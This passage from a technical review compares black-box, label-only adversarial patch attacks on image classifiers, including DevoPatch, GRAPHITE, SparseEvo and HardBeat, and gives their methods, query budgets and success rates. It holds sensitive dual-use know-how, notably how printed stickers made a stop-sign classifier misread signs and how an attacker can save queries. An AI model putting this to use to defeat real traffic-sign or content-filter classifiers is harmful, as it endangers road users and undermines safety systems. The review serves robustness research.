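| ViT-B | Mixer-B | 18.2% | 0% | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| Mixer-B | ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 0% | 30.5% | 21.6% |
| Mixer-B | ViT-B | 15.5% | 0% | 15.7% | 11.0% |

A patch made with gradients exploits the peculiarities of one network, so a second network almost never gives it the same wrong label. With DevoPatch's targeted patches, a second network gives the same label 10% to 20% of the time, at least a hundred times the 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 labels. The obvious explanation is that the patch shows real features of the target class, which supports the objection.

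On the other hand, at least four in five of these patches don't transfer. If each one showed an unmistakable toaster, the other networks should have returned "toaster" much more often. But DevoPatch shrinks each patch until the first network is about to change its answer, so a slight disagreement between two networks is enough to change the label. Testing a slightly larger rectangle from the same photograph, which might transfer far more often, would show how much of the failure comes from this shrinking.

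A visible toaster doesn't guarantee the label "toaster" either. Brown and colleagues' control photograph of one produced poor results, which they attribute to how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to label whichever thing is most salient.

If this is right, DevoPatch finds a piece of a photograph that is more salient to the network than what is still visible of the source object. The network then labels the image as one of two objects actually present, which is a milder failure than classifying a meaningless pattern as a toaster.

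The objection probably holds for a good share of the targeted successes, but the published results don't show how many. Chen and colleagues could find out by showing people the attacked images and asking which labels apply. These attacks can matter in practice even where the objection holds, because a person who wants to get a banned item past an automatic filter won't mind if the filter's label is partly right. The objection mainly affects how to interpret the 23.78% figure. If people can see the toaster too, the figure measures how much of a second object someone must add to change the label, and is weaker evidence of how easily a network makes mistakes.

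Untargeted patches are less open to this objection. They cover about 10% of the image on ResNet-152, and the results with plain colours show that an attacker can succeed without a second object by using a patch at most about 50% larger. However, a patch that covers a tenth of the image can completely hide a small object, such as a banana, in which case a person couldn't identify it either. If most of the object is still visible, the network has clearly failed, but the averages don't separate these cases from those where the patch covers the object.

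### What attacks on whole images show about starting points

Researchers have studied starting points more closely for attacks that end in a faint change to the whole image. Of these studies, *Copy and Paste* (Brunner, Diehl and Knoll, 2019) is the closest in method to DevoPatch. It showed that an attacker can begin by copying small patches from other images. On ImageNet, a version of the Boundary Attack needed 81% fewer queries with this start. The search then blended the copied patch away, whereas in DevoPatch the copied patch is the final result.

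Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, looked at which parts of a target-class image an attacker should keep. Their attack, TEA, assumes that edges, such as the outline of a toaster, do most to hold the label. It finds them with a standard filter that measures how sharply brightness changes and blurs the result into an edge mask, E, with values near 1 along edges and near 0 in smooth areas. It then moves the current image towards the source image:

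x_new = x_current + α·(x − x_current)·(1 − E)

Here x is the source image and α is the step size. Smooth areas such as the background move almost the full step, and the edges hardly move at all. TEA keeps taking longer steps until the target label no longer holds, which ends this stage. It then does the same within small squares where the two images still differ a lot, until 25 attempts in a row fail. An older attack then makes fine adjustments.

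Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs and four networks. To reduce the distance between the two images by 60%, TEA needed 251 queries on average, compared with 845 for the next fastest attack. This advantage faded as the number of queries grew. On ResNet-50, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 41.1 for TEA with its follow-up attack and 52.1 for the best competing attack. By 5,000 queries, both were at about 18.

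DevoPatch's dependence on its starting picture should not fade in this way, because the search never replaces the patch's contents, so a patch attacker has more reason to choose the picture carefully. But TEA's use of edges would be hard to copy, because a patch can't blend two images, and keeping only the edges would leave thin lines instead of a compact region. An attacker could start from rectangles that contain many edges, but researchers have not tested whether this makes the final patch smaller.

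An attacker may not need a starting picture for an untargeted attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes an attack that starts from random noise instead. The attack divides the source image into small blocks and breaks each block down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, much as JPEG compression does. It measures how much the strength of each pattern varies across the blocks, then generates random noise in which each pattern varies by the same amount. Generating the noise takes no queries, but the full attack uses about 15 to 25 queries to choose the block size.

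The idea is that networks tend to be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural images. On ResNet-50, an attacker moving in the direction of this noise had to change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.078 to reach a wrong label. Ordinary random noise required an average change of 0.363, and a photograph from another class required about as much, at 0.362.

Starting nearer to a wrong label seems to help only if the search can exploit it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* compared its new start with a photograph in attacks on a vision transformer, within 500 queries. With a search designed for the new start, the new start succeeded on 85.5% of images and the photograph on 76.0%. With an older search, the rates were 75.5% and 76.5%.

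This fits the plain-colour results in DevoPatch, where untargeted attacks also worked without a photograph. Photographs still made DevoPatch's patches smaller, though, so results for faint changes aren't enough reason for a patch attacker to abandon them. Filling the rectangle with this kind of noise would be simple to test, but it would probably fail for targeted attacks because the noise contains nothing about the target class. The researchers themselves doubt that it can steer an image towards a chosen label.

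Targeted attacks gain much more from the right picture. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose the direction for each value. One way to choose is to move each value of the source image towards the matching value in another picture. With a picture from the target class, this gave the target label at some strength for 10.1% of 5,000 ImageNet images, compared with 0.5% for a picture from another class. Even a picture from the target class usually fails, because the attack keeps the direction of each difference between the two pictures but ignores its size.

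GuidedRay makes up for this by trying many variations of the target-class image. It adds noise to the image, rotates it, crops and enlarges it, or shifts its colours. It queries the model once for each variation, at a strength that depends on the variation's distance from the source image. If the model returns the target class, the attack starts refining that pattern. Otherwise, it tries another variation. Most of the benefit came from this variety. When Yuan and colleagues gave an older attack one target-class image but no variations, it improved only modestly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

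Using more pictures also helped. The table shows the share of ImageNet images on which GuidedRay succeeded when it could change each pixel value by at most a fifth of the full range.

| Target-class images available | Success within 500 queries | Success within 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 71.4% |
| 30 | 36.2% | 77.4% |

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay starts from noise instead of a picture, and it had almost no advantage over the older attack, with 93.9% success against 93.4% after 5,000 queries. For both faint changes and patches, therefore, targeted attacks need a target-class picture, which matters less in untargeted attacks.

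Extra pictures raise a GuidedRay attacker's success rate, because the attacker may otherwise fail to find any usable start. Their benefit is untested for patches. A DevoPatch attacker can always use nearly the whole target-class image as the patch, so extra pictures could only reduce the patch area. The large spread between draws suggests that they could reduce it substantially.

Yuan and colleagues' one-query test would also be easy to adapt. An attacker with 30 photographs of toasters could cut the same central rectangle, covering perhaps 15% of the image, from each one and paste it into a separate copy of the source image. After these 30 queries, the attacker could run the full search only with the photographs that produced "toaster". This would miss photographs in which the toaster is off-centre, so the attacker might try a few positions for the rectangle.

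Altering the photograph before the search begins could also help. DevoPatch can't move the contents of its patch, but an attacker could shift the whole photograph to put the toaster over the banana. They could also shrink the photograph. A toaster at half the height and width takes up a quarter of the area, so the patch could be much smaller, provided that the model still recognises the toaster at that size.

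## Carving irregular patches that survive changes of view

DevoPatch can only make rectangular patches. *Robust Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes GRAPHITE, a label-only attack whose patches can take almost any shape. GRAPHITE is designed to make patches that an attacker could print as stickers and put on real traffic signs. These patches have to work from many distances and angles and in different light, whereas a DevoPatch patch only has to work in one digital image.

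GRAPHITE therefore has two goals, a small mask and a wrong label that survives changes of view. Feng and colleagues combine them by looking for the mask M and patch contents δ that minimise

λ₁·‖M‖₀ + λ₂·h(M) + P[f(t(x')) ≠ target class]

Here x' is the attacked image, as before, and ‖M‖₀ is the number of pixels in the mask. The function h lets the attacker penalise masks with unwanted properties, such as an awkward shape. The last term is the probability that the attack fails after t, a random change of viewpoint and lighting. Subtracting it from 1 gives the transform-robustness, the share of such changes under which the attack still succeeds. A larger patch usually survives more views, so the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much larger a patch the attacker will accept to gain robustness.

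### Why a free mask is hard to find

GRAPHITE chooses its mask on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each of the 1,024 cells can be in or out, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible masks, a number with 309 digits. DevoPatch chooses among fewer than a billion rectangles, even though its images are much larger.

Feng and colleagues prove that finding the smallest mask is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is set cover. Suppose each of several radio masts reaches certain towns, and a planner wants to know whether some k masts can reach every town. The proof lets each cell in one column of the grid stand for a mast. A mask scores 1 if the masts in it together reach every town and 0 otherwise, so anyone who could quickly find the smallest mask that scores 1 could also quickly solve the planner's problem.

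The proof as printed is flawed because it assumes that enlarging a mask never lowers its score, but its own scoring rule gives 0 to any mask with more than k masts. Applying the limit of k to the mask's size instead of its score fixes this, provided that the mask can consist of separate pieces. The proof also concerns the worst case over all possible scoring rules, and the problem may be easier for a real network. The result is a good reason to accept an approximate answer, but it doesn't show how far GRAPHITE's masks are from the smallest possible.

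One approximation starts with the whole target-class image and restores one pixel at a time from the source image, keeping each change if the label holds. This fails when the attacker sees only labels, because restoring a single pixel almost never changes the label, whether that pixel is important or useless.

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) includes results that show how little information such a search gains. It tests Pointwise, an older attack that restores one randomly chosen colour value per query. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 of these values, three per pixel. If every restoration kept the target label, 10,000 queries would restore 6.6% of the values. A pixel matches the source only when all three of its values do, so about 0.03% of the pixels would match and 99.97% would still differ.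 The reported median is also 99.97%. After 20,000 queries, the calculation gives 99.77%, and the paper reports 99.75%. Nearly every query must therefore have returned the target label, which the attacker could have guessed without making the query.

Restoring several values at once helps up to a point. In a test on 100 pairs of images, restoring eight values per query left 35% of the pixels different after 20,000 queries. Restoring 128 at a time made faster progress at first but stalled at 52%, probably because a large batch is more likely to include a value the label depends on.

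### SparseEvo and scattered pixels

Vo and colleagues' own attack, SparseEvo, also searches for a mask that takes some pixels from the target-class image and the rest from the source image. It keeps ten candidate masks. Each starts by taking about 200 randomly chosen pixels from the source and the rest, almost the whole image, from the target-class image.

To make a new mask, SparseEvo picks two candidates at random and mixes them, taking each entry from one or the other with equal probability. It then keeps a target-class pixel only where both the mixture and the best mask so far have one. Finally, it restores a small random fraction of the remaining target-class pixels, 0.1% in targeted attacks on ImageNet. The new mask replaces the worst candidate by the same rule as in DevoPatch, except that the fitness is the straight-line distance to the source.

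This works better than restoring pixels blindly because the candidates carry information from earlier queries. Where they differ at a pixel, at least one of them has kept the label without it. But every new mask is a subset of the best one, so the search can never restore a pixel that the best mask has lost, whereas DevoPatch's rectangle can grow again or move sideways.

Vo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 using 200 ImageNet pictures. In the targeted tests, they used five target classes for each picture. They counted an attack as successful only if the share of changed pixels stayed below a set limit.

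| Goal | Queries | Median share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 2,000 | 0.08% | 96.5% |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 0.08% | 99.0% |
| Targeted | 10,000 | 5.11% | 48.5% |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 0.76% | 99.1% |

In the targeted tests, a gradient-based attack with full access to the network changed a median of 0.61% of the pixels, so SparseEvo came close to it using only labels. In one example, changing 78 of the 50,176 pixels changed the predicted label from "traffic light" to "street sign".

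DevoPatch's targeted patches covered 23.78% of the image, about 30 times SparseEvo's 0.76%. The networks differ, and one figure is a mean and the other a median, but neither difference is likely to explain such a large gap. SparseEvo can pick useful pixels anywhere in the image, which probably accounts for most of it.

That freedom also means the result isn't a patch, because nothing confines the changed pixels to one region. This may not matter to an attacker who edits an image file, but 381 separate dots (0.76% of the image) would be hard to stick on a road sign in the right places. A camera would also blur them. If blurring averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, an isolated dot keeps only a ninth of its contrast. A solid square of about the same total area, 20 by 20 pixels, keeps its colours everywhere except near its edge.

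SparseEvo is hard to use for patches because nothing in its search favours neighbouring pixels. Chen and colleagues go too far in saying that its binary masks cannot define contiguous regions and so cannot represent patches, since DevoPatch's rectangles are binary masks too. GRAPHITE also uses a binary mask, but it removes small squares instead of single pixels and tests each mask under many changes of view.

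### How 100 labels make a score

To measure transform-robustness, GRAPHITE makes 100 altered copies of the attacked image and counts how many get the target label. Each copy combines several changes:

- a rotation of up to 50° to either side, with a change of viewing distance
- a slight error in cropping the sign out of the picture
- a change of brightness
- a blur of the patch, which imitates poor focus and loss of detail in printing

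Suppose an attacker wants a stop sign to be labeled "speed limit 30" and is choosing which of two squares to remove from the patch. The attack succeeds on 73 of the 100 copies without the first square and on 68 without the second, so removing the first seems to do less damage. A single query for each option would probably have returned the same label for both.

GRAPHITE's count of the simulated views that a patch survives resembles Ilyas and colleagues' count of noisy copies, but in GRAPHITE a higher count is also a goal of the attack, because a patch that survives more simulated views should survive more real ones.

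Each comparison value takes 100 queries and is still noisy. If the attacker draws new copies for each option and the true rates are 73% and 68%, the counts will put the options in the wrong order about one time in five. Using the same 100 changes of view for both options removes much of this noise, because both are then tested on the same easy and hard views. Using 1,000 copies per measurement reduces the random error by a factor of about three but takes ten times as many queries.

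### First the mask, then the pixels

Searching for the mask and its contents together would be too hard, so GRAPHITE searches for the mask first and then its contents. In the first stage, the contents come from a target-class image, as in DevoPatch, and only the mask changes. The search starts with a mask that covers the whole sign and shrinks the mask as follows.

1. **Ordering.** Measure how much each small square matters to transform-robustness and sort the squares from least to most important.
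2. **Coarse reduction.** Use bisection to find how far down this list the attacker can remove squares while keeping transform-robustness at 85% or more.
3. **Fine reduction.** Try the remaining squares one at a time. Remove a square if this improves the balance between area and robustness, but never let robustness fall below 65%.

Bisection is useful here because one measurement can justify removing many squares. But it relies on the order of the squares being roughly right, and squares can depend on each other. Two squares might each seem useless while the other is present, even though removing both would change the label.

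In the second stage, GRAPHITE keeps the mask fixed and improves the colours inside it. It tries adding each of ten small random patterns to the patch, averages the results to estimate which direction raises transform-robustness fastest, and moves the patch in that direction. Each measurement uses 100 copies, so the ten trials and a check of the new patch take 1,100 queries. The second stage is limited to 20,000 queries, enough for 18 such rounds. Finding the mask takes the other 106,000 or so queries in an average attack.

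GRAPHITE generates its random patterns on a 32 by 32 grid, then enlarges them to the size of the photograph. The coarse grid leaves fewer values to search over and produces details large enough for a camera to pick up.

Feng and colleagues first tried to adapt OPT, which looks for the nearest point with the wrong label. On a stop sign, ordinary OPT changed more than 90% of the pixels, and the wrong label survived fewer than 1% of the changes of view. They then confined OPT to a hand-chosen mask and required the wrong label to survive a minimum share of the changes of view, which they raised in steps. This used 4.9 to 12.8 million queries and reached only 60% to 85% robustness. With the same mask, maximising robustness directly reached 93.9% in about 199,000 queries.

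Both versions used 1,000 copies per measurement, so each step of OPT's bisection took 1,000 queries. OPT also used these queries to make the change fainter, which matters little for a sticker that people can see anyway.

### Results on traffic signs

Feng and colleagues tested GRAPHITE on a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, which was correct on 97.7% of its test images. They tried to make the classifier mislabel each kind of sign as every other kind, which gives 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs. On average, the patches had a transform-robustness of 77.8% and covered 16.63% of the image, and each attack took about 126,000 queries.

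These averages include failures, unlike DevoPatch's average areas, and results vary widely between pairs. Changing a speed limit of 80 to 30 took 13 of the 1,024 cells, or 1.3% of the image, and worked in 97% of the simulated views. The patch probably turns the 8 into a 3. If so, a person might also read the sign as 30, and the objection to DevoPatch's visible toasters applies too.

Triangular signs were the hardest to attack. Turning a "yield" sign into a stop sign failed in every simulated view, even with a patch of 436 cells, 43% of the image. Several other attacks on the same sign also ended with exactly 436 cells, which suggests that the search never removed anything from its starting mask. Feng and colleagues explain that a triangle doesn't have room for the whole target sign, and suggest shrinking the target picture to fit. They could also let the patch extend beyond the sign. In a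 test that allowed this, average robustness rose to 86.7% and the patch area fell to 14.4%, using about 149,000 queries.

For the physical tests, they printed patches and stuck them on a real stop sign. They photographed the sign from 14 positions, 5 to 40 feet away, taking five pictures at each position under three kinds of lighting. They also filmed the sign while driving towards it and tested every tenth frame.

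| Target label | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% |

The "speed limit 30" patch fooled the classifier in 201 of 210 photographs (95.7%). The first two patches did better on the real sign than in simulation, probably because the simulated views included more extreme angles and lighting. The 210 photographs cover only 42 different conditions for one sign and one classifier, with five nearly identical pictures of each, so they are weaker evidence than 210 independent photographs would be.

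The third patch had much the same simulated robustness as the second but failed completely outdoors. Feng and colleagues trace the failure to pure blue in the patch. GRAPHITE simulates lighting with gamma correction, which raises each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power. A value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.09 to 0.82, but 0 and 1 never change. The colour values of pure blue are all 0 or 1, so it looked the same in every simulated light, while the printed blue changed a great deal in the sun. When Feng and colleagues digitally darkened the outdoor photographs, the success rate rose from 0% to 52.9%.

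A patch's robustness to transformations is therefore limited by the accuracy of the simulation used to train it. Optimising against a simulation may also produce patches that exploit its errors, as the blue patch may have done. With three printed patches, two of which worked well, it is hard to say how often this happens.

Feng and colleagues also attacked OpenALPR, a program that reads number plates, by printing a border to fit around the plate. These attacks took about 13,000 queries on average. They were untargeted, so any misreading counted, and they used fewer simulated views. The search started from a picture with a grey rectangle over the plate, so it needed no photograph of another plate. With the border, the program misread one plate in 82.5% of photographs and a second plate in 67.5%, although it also misread the second plate in 17.5% of photographs without the border.

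### What 200 times as many queries buy

GRAPHITE can also run on a few hundred queries. In the lowest-query setting that Feng and colleagues tested, it goes through the squares in random order and tests each patch under a single simulated view. They then measured the finished patches under the usual 100 views. The table gives averages over all 1,806 pairs.

| Setting | Queries | Transform-robustness | Patch area |
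|---|---|---|---|
| One view, random order | 572 | 19.9% | 11.0% |
| 100 views, random order | 62,100 | 76.4% | 17.2% |
| 100 views, squares sorted first | 126,000 | 77.8% | 16.6% |

The attack that used the fewest queries found a patch that worked in at least one of the 100 views for 1,665 pairs, or 92.2%. On average, these patches took 566 queries, covered 10.5% of the image, and worked in about 22 of the 100 views.

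The full attack uses about 220 times as many queries as the version that uses the fewest, makes the patch 50% larger and works in nearly four times as many views. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the system under attack. Someone who uploads a picture to a website controls exactly what the classifier receives and needs only one version to work. A driver-assistance system may classify a sign many times as the car approaches. If it accepted a label only when at least six of ten views agreed, and the views were independent, a patch that works in 20% of views would succeed less than 1% of the time, while one that works in 78% would succeed about 95% of the time. Real video frames are far from independent, so the gap would be smaller, but the less robust patch would still be much less dangerous on a road.

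Most of this benefit comes from the first 62,000 queries. Sorting the squares by importance doubles the number of queries but adds only 1.4 points of robustness and reduces the patch's area by about half a point. An attacker who pays for queries, or worries that the operator will notice them, should probably skip the sorting.

DevoPatch's targeted attacks take about 1,260 queries, a hundredth of GRAPHITE's average, but this is less impressive given that they test each patch in only one view. The finished patch barely produces the target label, so a small change of angle may well make it fail. The closest comparison is with GRAPHITE's lowest-query setting, which uses a few hundred queries and produces similarly fragile patches. Even this comparison is loose, because telling 43 traffic signs apart is a different task from sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

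### Which attack came first

Chen and colleagues describe DevoPatch, published in July 2023, as the first investigation of label-only patch attacks. GRAPHITE dates from 2020 and was revised in 2022. It uses only the top label, restricts its changes to a small part of the image and fills that part with material from a target-class picture. Chen and colleagues discuss SparseEvo and several score-based patch attacks as earlier work, but not GRAPHITE.

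Their claim has some support under their definition of a patch as a single connected region. GRAPHITE's masks can have several separate pieces, and Feng and colleagues themselves treat patch attacks as a similar but narrower category. Feng and colleagues also found that GRAPHITE could get past PatchGuard, a defence designed for single patches, and they attributed this to the attack's spread-out masks.

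But this is a weak basis for claiming to be first. A sticker in two pieces poses much the same threat as a sticker in one, and GRAPHITE's method doesn't rule out a connected mask. If patches in several pieces count, GRAPHITE was a label-only patch attack three years before DevoPatch. Chen and colleagues can still reasonably claim to have introduced the search for the smallest single rectangle and made the first label-only comparison of patches on convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixer models.

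## Building one patch that works on many images

A GRAPHITE patch works from many viewpoints, but an attacker has to make a new one for each sign. An attacker could search for a universal patch once and then reuse it on new images. Tao, An and colleagues (2023) present HardBeat, which makes universal patches using only labels, in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*. They describe it as the first attack of its kind, which seems right. Earlier label-only studies, such as Hogan and Kailkhura's *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) and *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020), looked for universal changes to the whole image.

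HardBeat's patches are universal in a narrow sense. Each one is meant to make a classifier label any image from one source class, such as cats, as one target class, such as "dog". It always goes in the same place on the image. Brown and colleagues wanted their patch to work on pictures of anything, at any position. An attacker who wanted a ten-class classifier to label every image "dog" might need nine HardBeat patches, one for each of the other classes.

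### How 100 images make a score

Like GRAPHITE, HardBeat scores a patch by counting how often the model predicts the target label, but it pastes the patch into 100 different images from the source class, whereas GRAPHITE tests 100 simulated views of one sign.

This works because the images lie at different distances from the decision boundary, so a small improvement to the patch changes the labels of only the few images that were already close. The count also estimates how often the patch will work on cats the attacker has never seen.

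The score is useless if no image is near the boundary. If a patch and all similar patches fool none of the 100 cat images, the score is the same for all of them, and the attacker can't tell which changes to the patch help. HardBeat therefore needs to start with a patch that already fools some of the images.

### Finding a place and a first pattern

In the main experiments, the patch is a 7-by-7-pixel square in a 32-by-32-pixel image, or 4.79% of the image's area. It can go in any of 676 positions and contain any colours. HardBeat has to set 147 colour values, compared with about 15,000 for the 71-by-71-pixel patch discussed earlier. This is probably why it can design a patch from scratch, while DevoPatch has to cut one out of a photograph.

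HardBeat first tries random patterns in random locations and keeps the best combination. After 70% of these trials, it tries only locations within two pixels of the best one so far, because a patch that works in one location usually works nearly as well right beside it. It then keeps the location fixed and improves the pattern by adding random noise.

HardBeat starts with patterns that have unusually strong colours. It draws each colour value at random between −4 and 4, then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1, the darkest and brightest values possible. Half the values end up at 0, three-eighths at 1 and only one-eighth in between. On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found that these patterns started with higher success rates than patterns drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The strong colours might do worse in print, since pure blue ruined one of GRAPHITE's stickers outdoors.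 All the HardBeat tests were digital.

### A direction from four random changes

To improve the pattern, HardBeat adds several small random changes to the patch and tests each one on each image. It gives a change a score of 1 if the model returns the target label and −1 if it doesn't. For each image, it then computes

d = the average of (yⱼ − w)·hⱼ

where hⱼ is one of the changes, yⱼ is its score and w is the average score of all the changes on that image.

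Here is an invented example with one image of a cat and a single pixel of the patch. Each change raises or lowers the pixel's red, green and blue values by 10.

| Change | Red | Green | Blue | Label | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −10 | +10 | dog | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | +10 | +10 | −10 | cat | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −10 | +10 | +10 | cat | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 | cat | −1 | −0.5 |
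| **Direction** | **+2.5** | **−7.5** | **+2.5** | | | |

The average score is −0.5. The estimate for green is (1.5 × −10 − 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) / 4 = −7.5. The only change that worked was also the only one that lowered green, so following the estimate mostly means using less green. Four changes are enough to find this direction with three colour values, but with 147 values the estimate from one image is very rough, and HardBeat relies on averaging over many images.

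If all the changes on an image get the same label, subtracting the average label would leave only zeros, so HardBeat instead moves towards the average change if they all succeeded and away from it if they all failed.

### Which images to listen to

Directions from different images often cancel each other out. HardBeat therefore scales them all to the same length and gives more weight to images on which the attack is making progress. If r is the change in an image's average score since the previous step, the image's weight is eʳ when r is positive and ln(3 + r) otherwise.

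Suppose all the changes had failed on the cat in the previous step. Its average score would then have risen from −1 to −0.5, so its weight would be e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. An image whose score fell from 0 to −1 would get a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. When an image's score rises to 1 because every change succeeded, HardBeat divides its weight by five so that images it has already fooled don't dominate.

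The algorithm as printed does this only in the step when the score rises to 1. If the score then stays at 1, r is zero and the weight goes back up to ln 3 (about 1.10), which seems to defeat the purpose. An image on which every change keeps failing gets the same weight, even though its direction is close to random. A better rule may be possible, but even with this one, Tao and colleagues report a success rate of 80.1% for turning cats into dogs on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.9% for ordinary direction estimates.

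### Going back to earlier patches

HardBeat records the patches it has tried and their success rates. Before each step, it draws one of the four best, favouring those with higher rates. If the latest patch isn't among the four, the drawn patch always replaces it, so one bad step does little harm.

In about half of the steps, HardBeat also blends the drawn patch with another from its records, chosen for being both similar and successful. If p and q are the two patches, it continues from

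a·p + (1 − a)·q

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. Tao and colleagues assume that the region between two good patches is often good as well. Nothing guarantees this, but the results suggest that it helps. The table shows what happened on a CIFAR-10 classifier when they removed one component at a time. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and therefore 90 pairs of a source class and a target class.

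| Version | Pairs above 90% success | Pairs above 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Full HardBeat | 7 | 25 |
| Without returning to earlier patches | 7 | 20 |
| Without blending | 3 | 14 |
| Without weighting the images | 2 | 9 |

The benefit of returning to earlier patches is the least certain. When the researchers tried ten other combinations of minor settings, 17 to 26 pairs exceeded 50%, depending on the combination, so a drop from 25 to 20 could be due to chance. They also chose the settings using the same classifier. The chosen combination had seven pairs above 90%, while the others had four to six, so seven probably overstates the method's performance slightly.

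### What counts as a query

The attack's budget is 50,000 queries. If a query meant one patch tried on all 100 images, the attacker would be sending five million images. At the price Ilyas and colleagues calculated for Clarifai, this would cost about $12,000 instead of $120.

The paper never states how it counts queries, but the evidence strongly suggests that each query covers one image. In its description of the attacker, the model returns a label for "a given input image". GRAPHITE also took about 54,000 queries on traffic signs, with 50 images per class, and 120,000 to 160,000 on the other datasets, with 100 images per class. The count would not depend on the number of images if one query covered all of them. HardBeat's own query budget is also half as large on the traffic signs, at 25,000.

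On this reading, 50,000 queries are enough to test a patch on the full set of images only 500 times. Estimating a direction requires testing several changes per image. With four changes, each step would use 400 queries for the estimate and 100 to measure the new patch, so the search would end after at most 100 steps.

HardBeat's budget of 50,000 queries looks more reasonable when one patch is used on many images. DevoPatch needs about 1,260 queries for each targeted image, so 50,000 queries would be enough for about 40 DevoPatch attacks. An attacker with more images than that could save queries by using HardBeat, if it finds a patch that works. This comparison is rough because the two attacks were tested on very different images.

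### Results on eight classifiers

Tao and colleagues tested HardBeat on two classifiers for each of four datasets. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each contain ten kinds of animals and vehicles, SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and GTSRB contains the 43 kinds of traffic sign that GRAPHITE was tested on. The researchers attacked all 90 class pairs on each of the first three datasets and a random 200 of the 1,806 pairs on GTSRB.

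For comparison, the researchers adapted three label-only attacks to use many images. HopSkipJump, like HardBeat, estimates directions from random changes. It normally makes faint changes to a whole image, so they confined it to the same 7-by-7 square. GRAPHITE and SparseEvo make larger patches from a target-class image, so they cut the finished patches down to 49 pixels. Each cell shows how many pairs exceeded 90% success, followed by how many exceeded 50%.

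| Classifier | HopSkipJump | GRAPHITE | SparseEvo | HardBeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 25 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0 / 9 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 26 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 34 |
| SVHN, ResNet34 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 33 |
| STL-10, GoogleNet | 4 / 12 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 12 / 35 |
| STL-10, DenseNet121 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 21 |
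| GTSRB, MobileNet | 4 / 12 | 1 / 4 | 0 / 10 | 8 / 38 |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 8 / 17 | 2 / 9 | 2 / 17 | 20 / 49 |

HardBeat beats all three on every classifier. It also beats the two older search methods it combines, which are Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one patch to a neighbouring one and ignores earlier results, and a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of patches and mixes them. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, each of these produced four pairs above 50% and none above 90%. Score-based attacks adapted to use only labels also did worse than HardBeat.

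In absolute terms, though, HardBeat usually fails. Over the six ten-class classifiers, 41 of 540 pairs (8%) exceed 90% success and 174 (32%) exceed 50%. Tao and colleagues compare the successful pairs to vulnerabilities in a program, any one of which an attacker could exploit. The comparison is fair from the operator's point of view, but an attacker who needs one particular wrong label can't choose which pairs are vulnerable and will probably fail. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, most of the successful patches aim at "car", "bird" or "cat", perhaps because the network recognises those classes by simple features such as a few colours.

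The success rates may be slightly too high because the researchers seem to have taken the attack images from the same test set that they used to measure success. The evidence is that they used 50 images per class on GTSRB because some classes have fewer than 100 test images. On CIFAR-10, the attack images would be 100 of the 1,000 test images in each class, which would make little difference, but in the smallest GTSRB classes they would be more than half of the test images.

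Larger patches work better. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a 3-by-3 patch exceeded 50% success on 5 pairs, a 5-by-5 patch on 13 and a 7-by-7 patch on 25. Shape matters much less. Two other shapes with about the same area as the 7-by-7 patch did nearly as well or equally well: a 3-by-16 strip exceeded 50% on 25 pairs, and two separate 5-by-5 squares did so on 24.

More queries help on some pairs. In tests by Tao and colleagues, HardBeat ended above 80% on 11 pairs with this classifier, and about half of those had already passed 70% after 10,000 queries. The patch that makes the classifier label frogs as dogs improved much more slowly, reaching 60% after 25,000 queries and 95% after 50,000.

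HardBeat's patches cover about a fifth of the area of DevoPatch's targeted patches, which is surprising because Brown and colleagues found that universal patches had to be larger. But DevoPatch had to find a patch for every image, with 1,000 possible labels, whereas HardBeat was allowed to fail and usually had only ten labels. HardBeat's patches can also be any colour.

HardBeat's successes on animals and vehicles are more convincing than DevoPatch's because its patches are small. Forty-nine pixels can't show a recognisable dog or hide most of a cat, so the network is clearly wrong when the patch changes its label. Successes on house numbers and traffic signs are less convincing, because a well-placed square might also change which digit people see.

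### Why pieces of photographs don't generalise

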